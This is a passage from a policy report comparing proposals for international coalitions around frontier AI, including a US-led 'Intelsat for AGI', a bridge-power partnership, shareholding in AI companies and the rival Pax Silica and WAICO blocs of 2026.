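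Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This threshold is about 50 times the computing power used for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to an estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The project could change the threshold as methods improved. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

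It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project could slow down or pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and considers the extra control worth it. But rivals would see the project speed up before they saw it slow down.

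Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Only members could buy frontier chips.

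Countries that stayed outside would be "in good standing" if they could show that they had not trained models above the threshold without permission and had not attacked members. They could buy limited access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of this, and members would cut off all AI-related trade with them. These benefits and penalties are meant to give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or race on their own.

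### Who would control the project

The United States could make most decisions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, and that limiting their influence to those makes the project more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company does the work, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing. The founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over two thirds. All other countries combined would have at most 33%, just too little to block the founders if they voted together. Even if China bought every share on offer, it could not stop them from ruling that it was not in good standing.

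The allies have more protection, because any four of them could block a major decision, and that rule matters more than their 15%. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes (67.5%), enough to reach the two-thirds threshold alone, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

Because the weights are split so that any six founders could unlock the model, the eight allies could do so without the United States, and they would have half the computing power to run it on. If Washington seized the data centres on its territory, the others would still have a working system, much as the 1946 plan intended with atomic plants. Reagan's offer had no such fallback. But the fallback depends on the United States not having kept an unlocked copy of its own. An American company would also have done the training, so it would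 know how to make a better model, while the allies might struggle to maintain the old one.

The founders would depend on each other for supplies more than Intelsat's did. The United States needed no ally's technology to build its satellites, but it cannot make frontier chips without Dutch machines. That gives the allies bargaining power, and Forethought suggests they form a group first and negotiate with Washington together, as the Europeans did in 1964. The company doing the work would be the most vulnerable part of the project, because Washington could order it to cut off foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026. A treaty could forbid such an order, but if the United States broke the treaty, the allies would have to rely on their switches and their parts of the key.

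The plan does not stop the members' armed forces from using the technology. In 1964 the Pentagon hoped to use as much as half the capacity of the shared satellites. According to the State Department, Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system, and one of President Johnson's advisers warned that it would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical. The armed forces eventually got their own satellites. That solution would be harder to copy with AI, because one model can serve both soldiers and civilians. China's only protection would be the members' promise not to use the system against it, and the founders could withdraw that promise by voting that China was no longer in good standing.

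### Whose cost of falling behind would change

Under the plan, America's allies would clearly lose less by falling behind. If the United States built AGI alone, they might have no control over it and receive few of the profits. The plan would give them some control and a share of the profits, along with a fallback if the partnership broke down. They would also have less reason to build a rival system. Forethought calls such a system an "Airbus for AGI" and suggests that the allies threaten to build one to get Washington to negotiate.

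The effect on China depends on whether it stops training frontier models. If it stopped, it would be better off than if it lost a race to an American project that shared nothing. But it would benefit far less economically than the United States. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion, the United States would receive $520 billion, while China would receive roughly $9 billion from the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. China could increase this by buying shares, but it would still depend on its rivals for the technology.

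If China refused, it would be worse off than before. It would face nine countries pooling their money and talent, and it would have no legal access to frontier chips and no AI-related trade with any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to China and losing to the United States alone is worth −60, so the stakes are 160. If losing to the larger group is worth −100, the stakes rise to 200, and in the spending contest described earlier each side would spend a quarter more.

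The plan tries to avoid this by offering China an alternative to racing. Suppose stopping is worth −20, because China would be safe but dependent. Leaving aside the burden of the race itself, China would then do better to race only if it saw more than a 40% chance of winning, so a weak rival would stop. But if China saw a 50% chance that the founders would break their promises and leave it as badly off as if it had lost, stopping would be worth −60, and China would race if it put its chance of winning above 20%. The plan therefore works best against a rival that is far behind and trusts the founders, and could make things worse with one that is close behind and doesn't trust them.

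### Why not the United Nations

Forethought prefers a club led by the United States mainly because it seems more likely to happen. Washington would have to agree to any such project and would probably not join one it could not largely control. A small group can also reach agreement faster. In the 1960s American officials kept the satellite talks away from the UN because they feared that the Soviet Union would delay them and that poorer countries would insist on one vote each.

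The other reasons are about who would end up with power. A UN project might have to make concessions to authoritarian governments, and China or Russia could block it with a Security Council veto. Forethought also expects a group of democracies to be less likely than a single country to turn AGI into a tool of dictatorship, since each member would want protection against the others.

The note acknowledges that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that leaving China out "could lead to racing or conflict". It also calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population. Its priority is to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, and a club of nine might well achieve that. A neutral coalition aims instead to make both leading states less afraid of losing, so China's absence is a much bigger problem for it. Belfield's similar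 proposal, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of five steps.

### Shares in AI companies

A rival could also gain a stake in the leader's AI without a treaty, by buying shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, be free to invest in them. One country might own up to 20% of a company. He notes that the world is already fairly close to this arrangement, since anyone can buy shares in firms such as Alphabet, Google's owner.

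It has practical advantages over an Intelsat for AGI. Private investors would pay for it, existing company law would govern it, and nobody would have to negotiate a new organisation. It would also spread ownership more widely than a national project would. If every American had an equal stake in a government project and foreigners had none, nearly 96% of the world's people would own nothing. Bostrom estimates that such a project would score 0.96 on a standard measure of inequality, where 1 means that one person owns everything, compared with about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's current share ownership.

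A large stake might bring very little control. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry one vote each, while shares for founders and other key investors could carry as many as 1,000. If China owned 20% of a company in one-vote shares, other investors owned 79% in one-vote shares, and the founders owned 1% in 1,000-vote shares, China would have less than 2% of the votes. The US government could still decide what the company could sell and to whom, as it did with Anthropic.

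The host government could go further and nationalise the company, impose a special tax on its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom takes this danger seriously, since a company that made enormous profits while putting people out of work would be a tempting target. Suggested protections include public promises, treaties and keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys, so that American data centres would stop working if enough of them objected to a seizure.

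Bostrom relies most on the investors to protect the company from confiscation. If powerful Americans owned shares, they would resist a government that tried to seize it. Mining firms in unstable countries take on prominent local families as partners for the same reason. This should help against a general seizure, but it would help less if the government took only a hostile state's shares, because American investors would lose nothing directly and might even gain.

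The danger of seizure is also greatest when a rival would most need the money. Suppose China's stake would be worth $2 trillion if an American company built AGI. If relations stayed good, the chance of losing the stake might be 5%, so it would be worth $1.9 trillion on average. In a confrontation, the chance might be 90%, so the stake would be worth $200 billion on average. A Chinese government deciding whether to abandon its own AI programme would care mostly about its stake in a confrontation. Even a stake that nobody could seize would, like other ways of sharing profits, leave the military balance unchanged.

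Bostrom accepts that shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals give up their own projects, and that they might continue even if they fully trusted the United States to respect their property. Shareholding might make them slightly less hurried, and it could do more if a rival already had strong reasons to stop, for instance if everyone saw the race as extremely dangerous, or if one American company was so far ahead that competing looked futile. A government that stopped could then own part of the winning company instead of getting nothing, and officials and business leaders who had invested their own money would have a personal reason to support stopping.

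## A coalition without the two leaders: the bridge-power partnership

An "Intelsat for AGI" would give America's allies a share of the winning system but leave Washington with most of the control. Countries that want more independence could try to build frontier AI without either superpower. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's Blueprint of November 2025 sets out how "bridge powers" might do this. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning.

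The Blueprint's stated aims are to protect members' sovereignty, democratic values, economic growth, innovation and national security, and to give them more bargaining power over global rules for AI. Slowing the race between the United States and China is not one of these aims, so any effect on that race would be a by-product.

### Dependency or weakness

A country that cannot build frontier AI can buy it from American or Chinese companies, but then it depends on them. The supplier, or the government behind it, could copy sensitive data, hold back the best features, raise prices or cut off the service. The US government's order to Anthropic, seven months after the Blueprint appeared, showed how suddenly a service could stop. If the country uses less foreign AI instead, it becomes weak as states with better systems pull ahead in industry, science and war. Dependency is especially risky for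 governments because citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on foreign AI, whereas a company can change suppliers.

A country could download open models for free, and in late 2025 some were only about three months behind the best closed ones in certain abilities. But the Blueprint predicts that security agencies will press companies not to release open models once these become dangerous, which would widen the gap. Licences can also restrict use, and the one for Meta's Llama models forbids most military uses. A country could instead back a company of its own, a "national champion", but if every country did this, each would pay separately for the same expensive machines.

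Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that a country can depend on foreign AI without being weak. If it can move its data and software between suppliers and keeps an open model in reserve, no single supplier can cut off its access to AI. This costs much less than building a frontier model.

### Pooling compute, talent and data

The Blueprint measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. In October 2025 the United States had about 1,079,000 and China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them, about a third of China's total and a fourteenth of the United States' total.

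The leaders' spending advantage has since grown. The Blueprint expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Korea more than tripled its AI budget for 2026, but only to $6.7 billion. Chatham House calculates that the EU's €20 billion plan for computing centres was worth about 5% of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre programme.

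The EU's largest planned centres, called gigafactories, are also late. The Blueprint counted on five by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips, but the European Commission only asked for bids in July 2026. It offered up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings does not expect the first to open until about the middle of 2028.

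Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short piece on the OECD's website arguing for the Blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Ten countries could split a $6.6 billion training run equally, paying $660 million each, and each could then run the model as much as it needed.

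The Blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost that much in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cost of a leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. Both figures extend past trends, so small changes in the assumed growth rate change them a lot. The Blueprint has training costs multiplying by 2.4 each year. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank CFG, has them multiplying by 3.5, which would make the 2028 run cost about $21 billion. The Blueprint also reports much higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028.

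Talent looks more promising. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The Blueprint proposes to "call home" many of them with good salaries, powerful computers and a more responsible way of working. But the count would include a French-born researcher who has spent twenty years in California. It also ranks people by citations, which take years to build up, while a new laboratory would need many engineers who have recently trained very large models.

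Members could also share data. Most training text is already public, but companies pay heavily for answers that experts write and check, and members could split that cost. They would not need to hand over sensitive records. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are developing ways for each computing centre to contribute to joint training without sending its data elsewhere.

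The partnership would have a few main sites, rather than one per member, so that its best researchers could work together. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people and get rights to use the models in return. Governments would oversee the managers but leave most decisions to them, because seeking consensus has slowed earlier international projects. The Blueprint does not name members or set voting rules.

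It also leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or release them openly. Only an open release would protect every country that was behind, including a superpower.

Some bridge powers have begun to pool resources. Canada and Germany signed a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" in February 2026, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. France, Germany and the European Commission planned an early-2026 launch for a non-profit frontier laboratory that partners outside Europe could join. CFG welcomed the plan but wanted the laboratory to concentrate on reliable AI that users could understand and control.

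### How it might slow a race or add a racer

The Blueprint calls its members "trusted brokers" in a commercial rather than a diplomatic sense, meaning that industries that need reliable AI would trust suppliers in countries with strong data protection and dependable courts.

A trusted supplier could still make winning the race less valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leading in AI is worth 100 to the United States and trailing is worth −60, and that 40 of the 100 comes from other countries' dependence on American AI. If the partnership took half of those customers, leading would be worth 80, and the stakes (the gap between leading and trailing) would fall by one eighth, from 160 to 140. In the spending contest described earlier, a third equal racer has to cut the stakes by more than a quarter to avoid raising total spending, so a new supplier would have to do more than win customers.

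The partnership would also be a fallback for countries that fell behind, but probably not for either superpower. China has almost three times the computing power of the six G7 countries, so it could lose the race to the United States and still have better AI than the partnership could offer. The partnership would be a useful fallback for China only if it overtook China or its members knew of something China did not, such as a serious flaw in widely used software.

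Members might have more influence on the race through diplomacy. The Blueprint predicts that countries with their own frontier models will have more say over international rules, and they could use it to press both superpowers to slow down. Forethought's essay on how middle powers can avoid being left behind lists this among the benefits of making them stronger, alongside drawbacks that include a higher chance of war and fiercer competition to build dangerous technology.

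The Blueprint calls for the partnership to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it, and warns that time is running out. A project with those goals would add a third competitor to the race, whatever its members' motives. But it might also replace several smaller competitors by absorbing national programmes such as South Korea's. Crawford and colleagues report that South Korea already wants to become the third AI superpower.

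A project that stayed slightly behind the frontier would not avoid the problem entirely. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* suggests that middle powers fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the best models, to keep the race competitive rather than to win it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* likewise says that competitive open models could lower the stakes of frontier competition for many countries.

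Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described in an interview for 80,000 Hours how Washington would see an open model that followed four months behind American ones. American security agencies would have only four months to defend against each new dangerous capability before every terrorist group had it, and American companies would have only four months to sell each advance before a free version undercut them. Each lead would be worth less to the companies, which should calm the race, but they would also have more reason to rush out the next model.

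### Whether the partnership would be neutral

The partnership does well on control. Neither superpower would be a member, so neither would have a right to change its models, choose who uses them or switch them off.

The partnership does much worse on supplies. The Blueprint says in its notes that the computing power members need means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs", the chips that train and run AI, and that the plan assumes members can keep buying them. Under an embargo, members could still use the model they already had, but they would struggle to train the next one, and within a year or two they might be as far behind as when they started. This dependence is hard to avoid. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster that will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings.

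The United States depends on the likely members too. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply it with memory chips, materials and the machines that make advanced chips. Brookings thinks this dependence should encourage restraint on all sides, but advises against using it as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

The partnership might not be neutral in a conflict. The Blueprint promises to help members "strengthen their military capabilities". It also argues that defence planning should not rely on systems that a foreign supplier can withdraw, which suggests that members' armed forces would use the shared models. If the members were mostly European countries, Canada and Japan, nearly all would be American allies, and Chinese planners would have little reason to expect the group to stay out of a war over Taiwan. Washington might see the partnership as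 a rival supplier that it could not control.

The founders could improve on this by forbidding members to use the models for attack, offering the same defensive tools to both superpowers, and admitting countries allied with neither. The Blueprint neither proposes nor rules out these steps.

### How Bengio's proposals changed

Two years earlier, in August 2023, Bengio told American government advisers that the most urgent step was to talk to China (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He wanted the two countries to agree on standards for managing AI risks and to promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's governments and economies. He also proposed a network of laboratories in democratic countries, "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The network would have a rule against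 using AI for domination. Unlike a bridge-power partnership, this coalition would include the United States, one of the two leaders.

A month later, Bengio (2023) described the network in detail in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. The laboratories would be non-profit and independent of any government, though governments would provide most of the money. Their only mission would be building AI that could defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals. They would share their findings with each other but keep many of them secret from everyone else. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or one democracy collapsed, the other laboratories would have systems about as capable. An umbrella organisation with links to the United Nations would set the rules and share some safety methods with all countries.

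Those rules would have forbidden the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, because that "would stimulate an AI arms race". China might still have doubted the promise, since the laboratories would have done secret work with their members' security agencies. But the ban addressed the security dilemma directly, and the Blueprint has no similar rule. The omission may not mean that Bengio changed his mind, since a stronger army is not the same as dominance and he was only one of the Blueprint's 29 authors.

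Bengio's concern about concentrated power continued in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), which asked who would control superhuman AI and whether such power could threaten democracy. In 2025 he called for broader sharing. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises a talk in which he argued that the world must manage advanced AI as a global public good and not leave it to markets or rival states. His *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) made the same case in December, a month after the Blueprint appeared. The Blueprint's partnership is closer to a club, because members would get guaranteed access and outsiders would not. The Blueprint does suggest that the partnership could become a global public good if it showed that countries can develop AI responsibly together.

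By September 2026, Bengio was putting more weight on whether anyone should build such systems at all. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before they trained it, and he called the race a result of choices rather than "a law of nature". *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that by early December he had also written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Under his proposal, a bridge-power laboratory would have to pass the same safety checks as any other, which could make it hard to keep up with competitors that faced none.

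### Whether middle powers could pay for it

The largest cost estimate comes from Leicht, a sceptic who takes the idea seriously. Before the June shutdown, *Import Imperatives* argued that middle powers should do without frontier models of their own and instead use a mix of less advanced domestic models and contracts with several foreign suppliers. After the shutdown, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) worked out what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would require.

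| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run in 2028 | $6.6 billion | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| One leading computing cluster in 2028 | $20.6 billion | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| A joint effort on industrial AI over several years | Several hundred billion dollars | Brookings |
| A frontier project over four years | About $500 billion | Leicht |

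The estimates differ so much mainly because they cover different costs. The Blueprint's figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and every run after the first, and the Blueprint notes that leading laboratories may start several such projects a year. Leicht includes all of this. He budgets $275–300 billion for about 3 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them, which would need 5–6 gigawatts of power, and another $25 billion to buy roughly half of the middle powers' existing AI companies. He warns that his numbers could be far off, but thinks they are roughly the right order of magnitude.

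Three million chips would be 38 times the total the Blueprint counted for the six G7 countries. That ratio doesn't account for each new chip doing more work than an H100.

The Blueprint's supporters answer that the partnership should invest in new methods instead of matching American spending. They point to China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came close to the leaders while spending less. Leicht replies that the low cost figures people quote for Chinese models cover only the final training run. A laboratory also needs computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that now write much of its code. He thinks new methods deserve some money, but that a company with far more computing power will probably find any breakthrough first.

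Even Leicht's figure is affordable in principle. It comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies are expected to spend in 2026. If the EU paid for everything, the project would take about 0.7% of its GDP. This estimate uses Brookings's exchange rate, which puts the annual cost at about €107 billion, and infers GDP from the roughly €2 trillion a year that EU public authorities spend on goods and services, which is 13.6% of GDP.

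The political obstacles are greater. Leicht told Reed (2026) that probably no finance ministry would agree to pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, his June 2026 estimate would rise to $600 billion for a start in December and $900 billion for a start in mid-2028, when Europe's first gigafactory may open.

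Brookings thinks governments could raise more money by promising to buy AI products than by paying for research. If they committed part of their normal purchasing to AI from member countries, companies could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with its early customers. Brookings would spend the money on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and transport, where buyers care who controls the system. It is wary of repeating Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards and pilots but no serious competitor to American companies.

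Washington could also stop the project. Besides withholding chips, it could deny the new laboratory American coding agents, which its engineers would want from the first day. It could threaten members with tariffs or less help with security, or offer one of them a generous deal to leave. Leicht therefore thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Britain's technology minister, Liz Kendall, has promised to work with other middle powers on AI security, but insists that this should not be seen as weakening ties with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. To keep members from leaving, Leicht would have them contribute most of the money and staff at the start, in a form they could not easily take back.

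### Bargaining for access instead

Many researchers advise middle powers to spend their effort elsewhere. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI in their governments and economies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the right choice depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington will have the means and the motive to restrict access to the best systems. The paper finds that controlling an irreplaceable part of the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in the dangerous ones.

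The Netherlands already has such a position, because ASML is the only company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips. But guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, points out that this gave the Dutch very little leverage in talks over export controls, because the United States could apply pressure through security, finance and trade. He proposes that middle powers pool such positions and bargain together for access to American AI. If that failed, the same alliance could try to build its own model. This would cost far less than $500 billion, though Washington could still get members to leave one at a time.

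Forethought's essay also recommends that middle powers bargain, and argues that catching up by building frontier AI would be too hard for them. It proposes that they help the United States beat China in return for access to American models, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses. They might also demand switches that could disable American data centres if the United States broke its word.

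These plans cost less than a frontier laboratory but are less neutral. A coalition that helps the United States against China in exchange for access to American AI makes its members safer and China more isolated. The coalition could restrain Washington by threatening to change sides, but each superpower would then also fear that the other might win over the countries that supply everyone's chips.

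### Uniting to prevent superintelligence

A very different proposal would have middle powers stop anyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence. Members would sign a binding agreement and join a system to check that nobody was doing the most dangerous AI research. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

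The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Meeting the population requirement would take a broader group than Leicht's. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so the agreement would probably need India or several other large developing countries.

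This coalition would slow a race by penalizing states that race rather than by protecting the state that falls behind. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the state left behind gets 0. If sanctions took 1.5 from any state that raced, a lone racer would get 2.5, so a state would do better to hold back if its rival did. But if the rival raced, racing would still give 0.5, compared with 0 for holding back. Sanctions would have to take more than 2 to make holding back the better choice in both cases. If a second coalition protected the state left behind, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, sanctions of 1.5 would be enough. Protection and sanctions could therefore work better together than either would alone.

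The two kinds of coalition would be hard to combine, however. A bridge-power laboratory near the frontier might itself break the agreement, and countries that had spent hundreds of billions on it would be reluctant to stop. A partnership that shared only defensive tools and older models would fit the agreement much better.

The agreement would apply the same limits to the United States and China, and its members would need no American chips to enforce it. Cutting off trade would still hurt them, and both superpowers could retaliate. The right of self-defence is the most dangerous part, because a middle power that attacked an American or Chinese data centre would be attacking a nuclear-armed state. Waiting makes members more likely to invoke that right, because the plan's supporters accept that a superpower that believes it is close to a decisive advantage may put up with complete economic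 isolation for the chance to win.

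## Whether a coalition can stay neutral: the American and Chinese AI blocs of 2026

Many of the countries that might form a neutral coalition have already joined an AI bloc led by one of the two rivals. The United States leads Pax Silica, which tries to secure the supplies AI depends on. China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Leicht thought the EU, Canada and Australia were the most likely founders of an independent frontier project, but the EU and Australia belong to Pax Silica, and Canada has taken part as a guest.

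### What the American bloc offers and asks

Pax Silica covers everything from mines and power stations to chips, data centres and models. Governments signed its founding declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The institute lists nine early members: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and Australia. By June 2026 India, Germany, Qatar and Kazakhstan had joined, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) put the total membership at 22.

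At a summit that month, 35 countries and regions signed a broader statement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The one-page *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* offers wider access to computing power, more cross-border investment, and joint research on energy, minerals and chips. In return, signatories support regulation that encourages innovation. They commit to very little, since they only "aim", "plan" and "endeavor" to do these things. The statement does not mention China or forbid signatories to join other groups. But it uses the word "trusted" six times without defining it, which leaves Washington a lot of room to decide later who qualifies.

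American officials have firmer aims than the statement suggests. They want partners to adopt export controls and stop relying on adversaries for minerals, chips and models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers call Pax Silica a "club" whose members could control the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

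The Trump administration also opposes working with international bodies on AI rules, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Instead, it offers allies AI technology that the White House describes as "sovereign" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that buys such a system might own the data centre and decide who uses it, but it would still need American approval to replace the chips.

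Chatham House describes the group as a "coalition of capabilities", because its members trade economic benefits and do not claim to share democratic values. That makes it easier to admit countries such as Qatar and Kazakhstan. It may also make members quicker to turn to other partners that offer more.

The United States and nine partners have signed a "Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration" on supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The bloc has little money of its own so far. Officials have proposed a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but it is unclear how they will pay for either.

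### What the Chinese bloc offers and asks

WAICO is a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, reviving an earlier Chinese proposal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Chinese government says it is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

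The first members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July, among them Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to a notice published by Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China had ratified the agreement and its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to a blog post by Mchunu (2026), *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*. By comparison, Intersputnik, the Soviet alternative to Intelsat, started with nine members, all of them communist countries.

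WAICO's main jobs are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that President Xi Jinping presents the organisation as an answer to the call of the "Global South". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

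The Chinese ministry's summary of the agreement lists no duties for members, but they could still gradually become tied to China. If a government built its tax and health systems around standards written in Shanghai, switching to American systems would be expensive, even if every WAICO member had voted for those standards.

Pax Silica helps its members join American supply chains, and WAICO helps its members use mostly Chinese technology, but neither bloc gives members joint control of a frontier system. Both could make falling behind less harmful for their members, but neither makes it less harmful for the rival superpower.

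### A letter telling countries to choose

In August, Reuters saw an undated draft of a State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. Officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment, and that a country could not combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they added. The draft did not name China, but Reuters reported that the United States was preparing to exclude countries that also joined China's group.

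This went well beyond what the signatories had agreed to. Pax Silica is not binding, and roughly a third of the 35 had not joined it. According to Reuters, Washington hoped that making countries choose would deprive China of resources in the race for the best AI. If that worked, China would lose more by falling behind, whereas a neutral coalition is meant to reduce what a country loses that way.

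Chinese commentators reacted angrily. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi and Yin (2026) quote the trade specialist Li Yong, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" across the world market. Li predicted that the demand would fail because countries want to make their own choices. Another Chinese analyst, Hu Qimu, argued that the two economies need each other because American algorithms make money only when factories and other businesses use them. Both men were defending their government's position, but the article also gives an example that supports them. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apple has been testing Chinese memory chips because of the worldwide shortage, although the Trump administration does not want the company to buy them.

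Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send the letter. A week later, the State Department had still not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). By late October, whether or not the letter had been sent, the department had told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

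The word "substantively" may be a concession. The objection in the draft was to membership itself, but under the October wording a country could perhaps stay in WAICO if it did little there. The vagueness also helps Washington, because a government that does not know how much participation is allowed will probably stay well below the limit.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

As of August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Kazakhstan's government has long tried to keep useful relations with competing powers, which it calls a "multi-vector" foreign policy.

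Kazakhstan hopes to gain technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the AI supply chain from the American side. It has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners. Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Membership of WAICO also gives Kazakhstan a say in AI standards, and Xi has promoted China's open-weight models to countries that cannot afford the leading closed ones, according to Haidar's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026).

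Kazakhstan's materials give it bargaining power. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American nuclear power stations that year, second only to Canada. It also makes fuel pellets, copper and titanium, and a company there plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. The United States wants these materials for its AI industry, so expelling Kazakhstan would hurt both sides.

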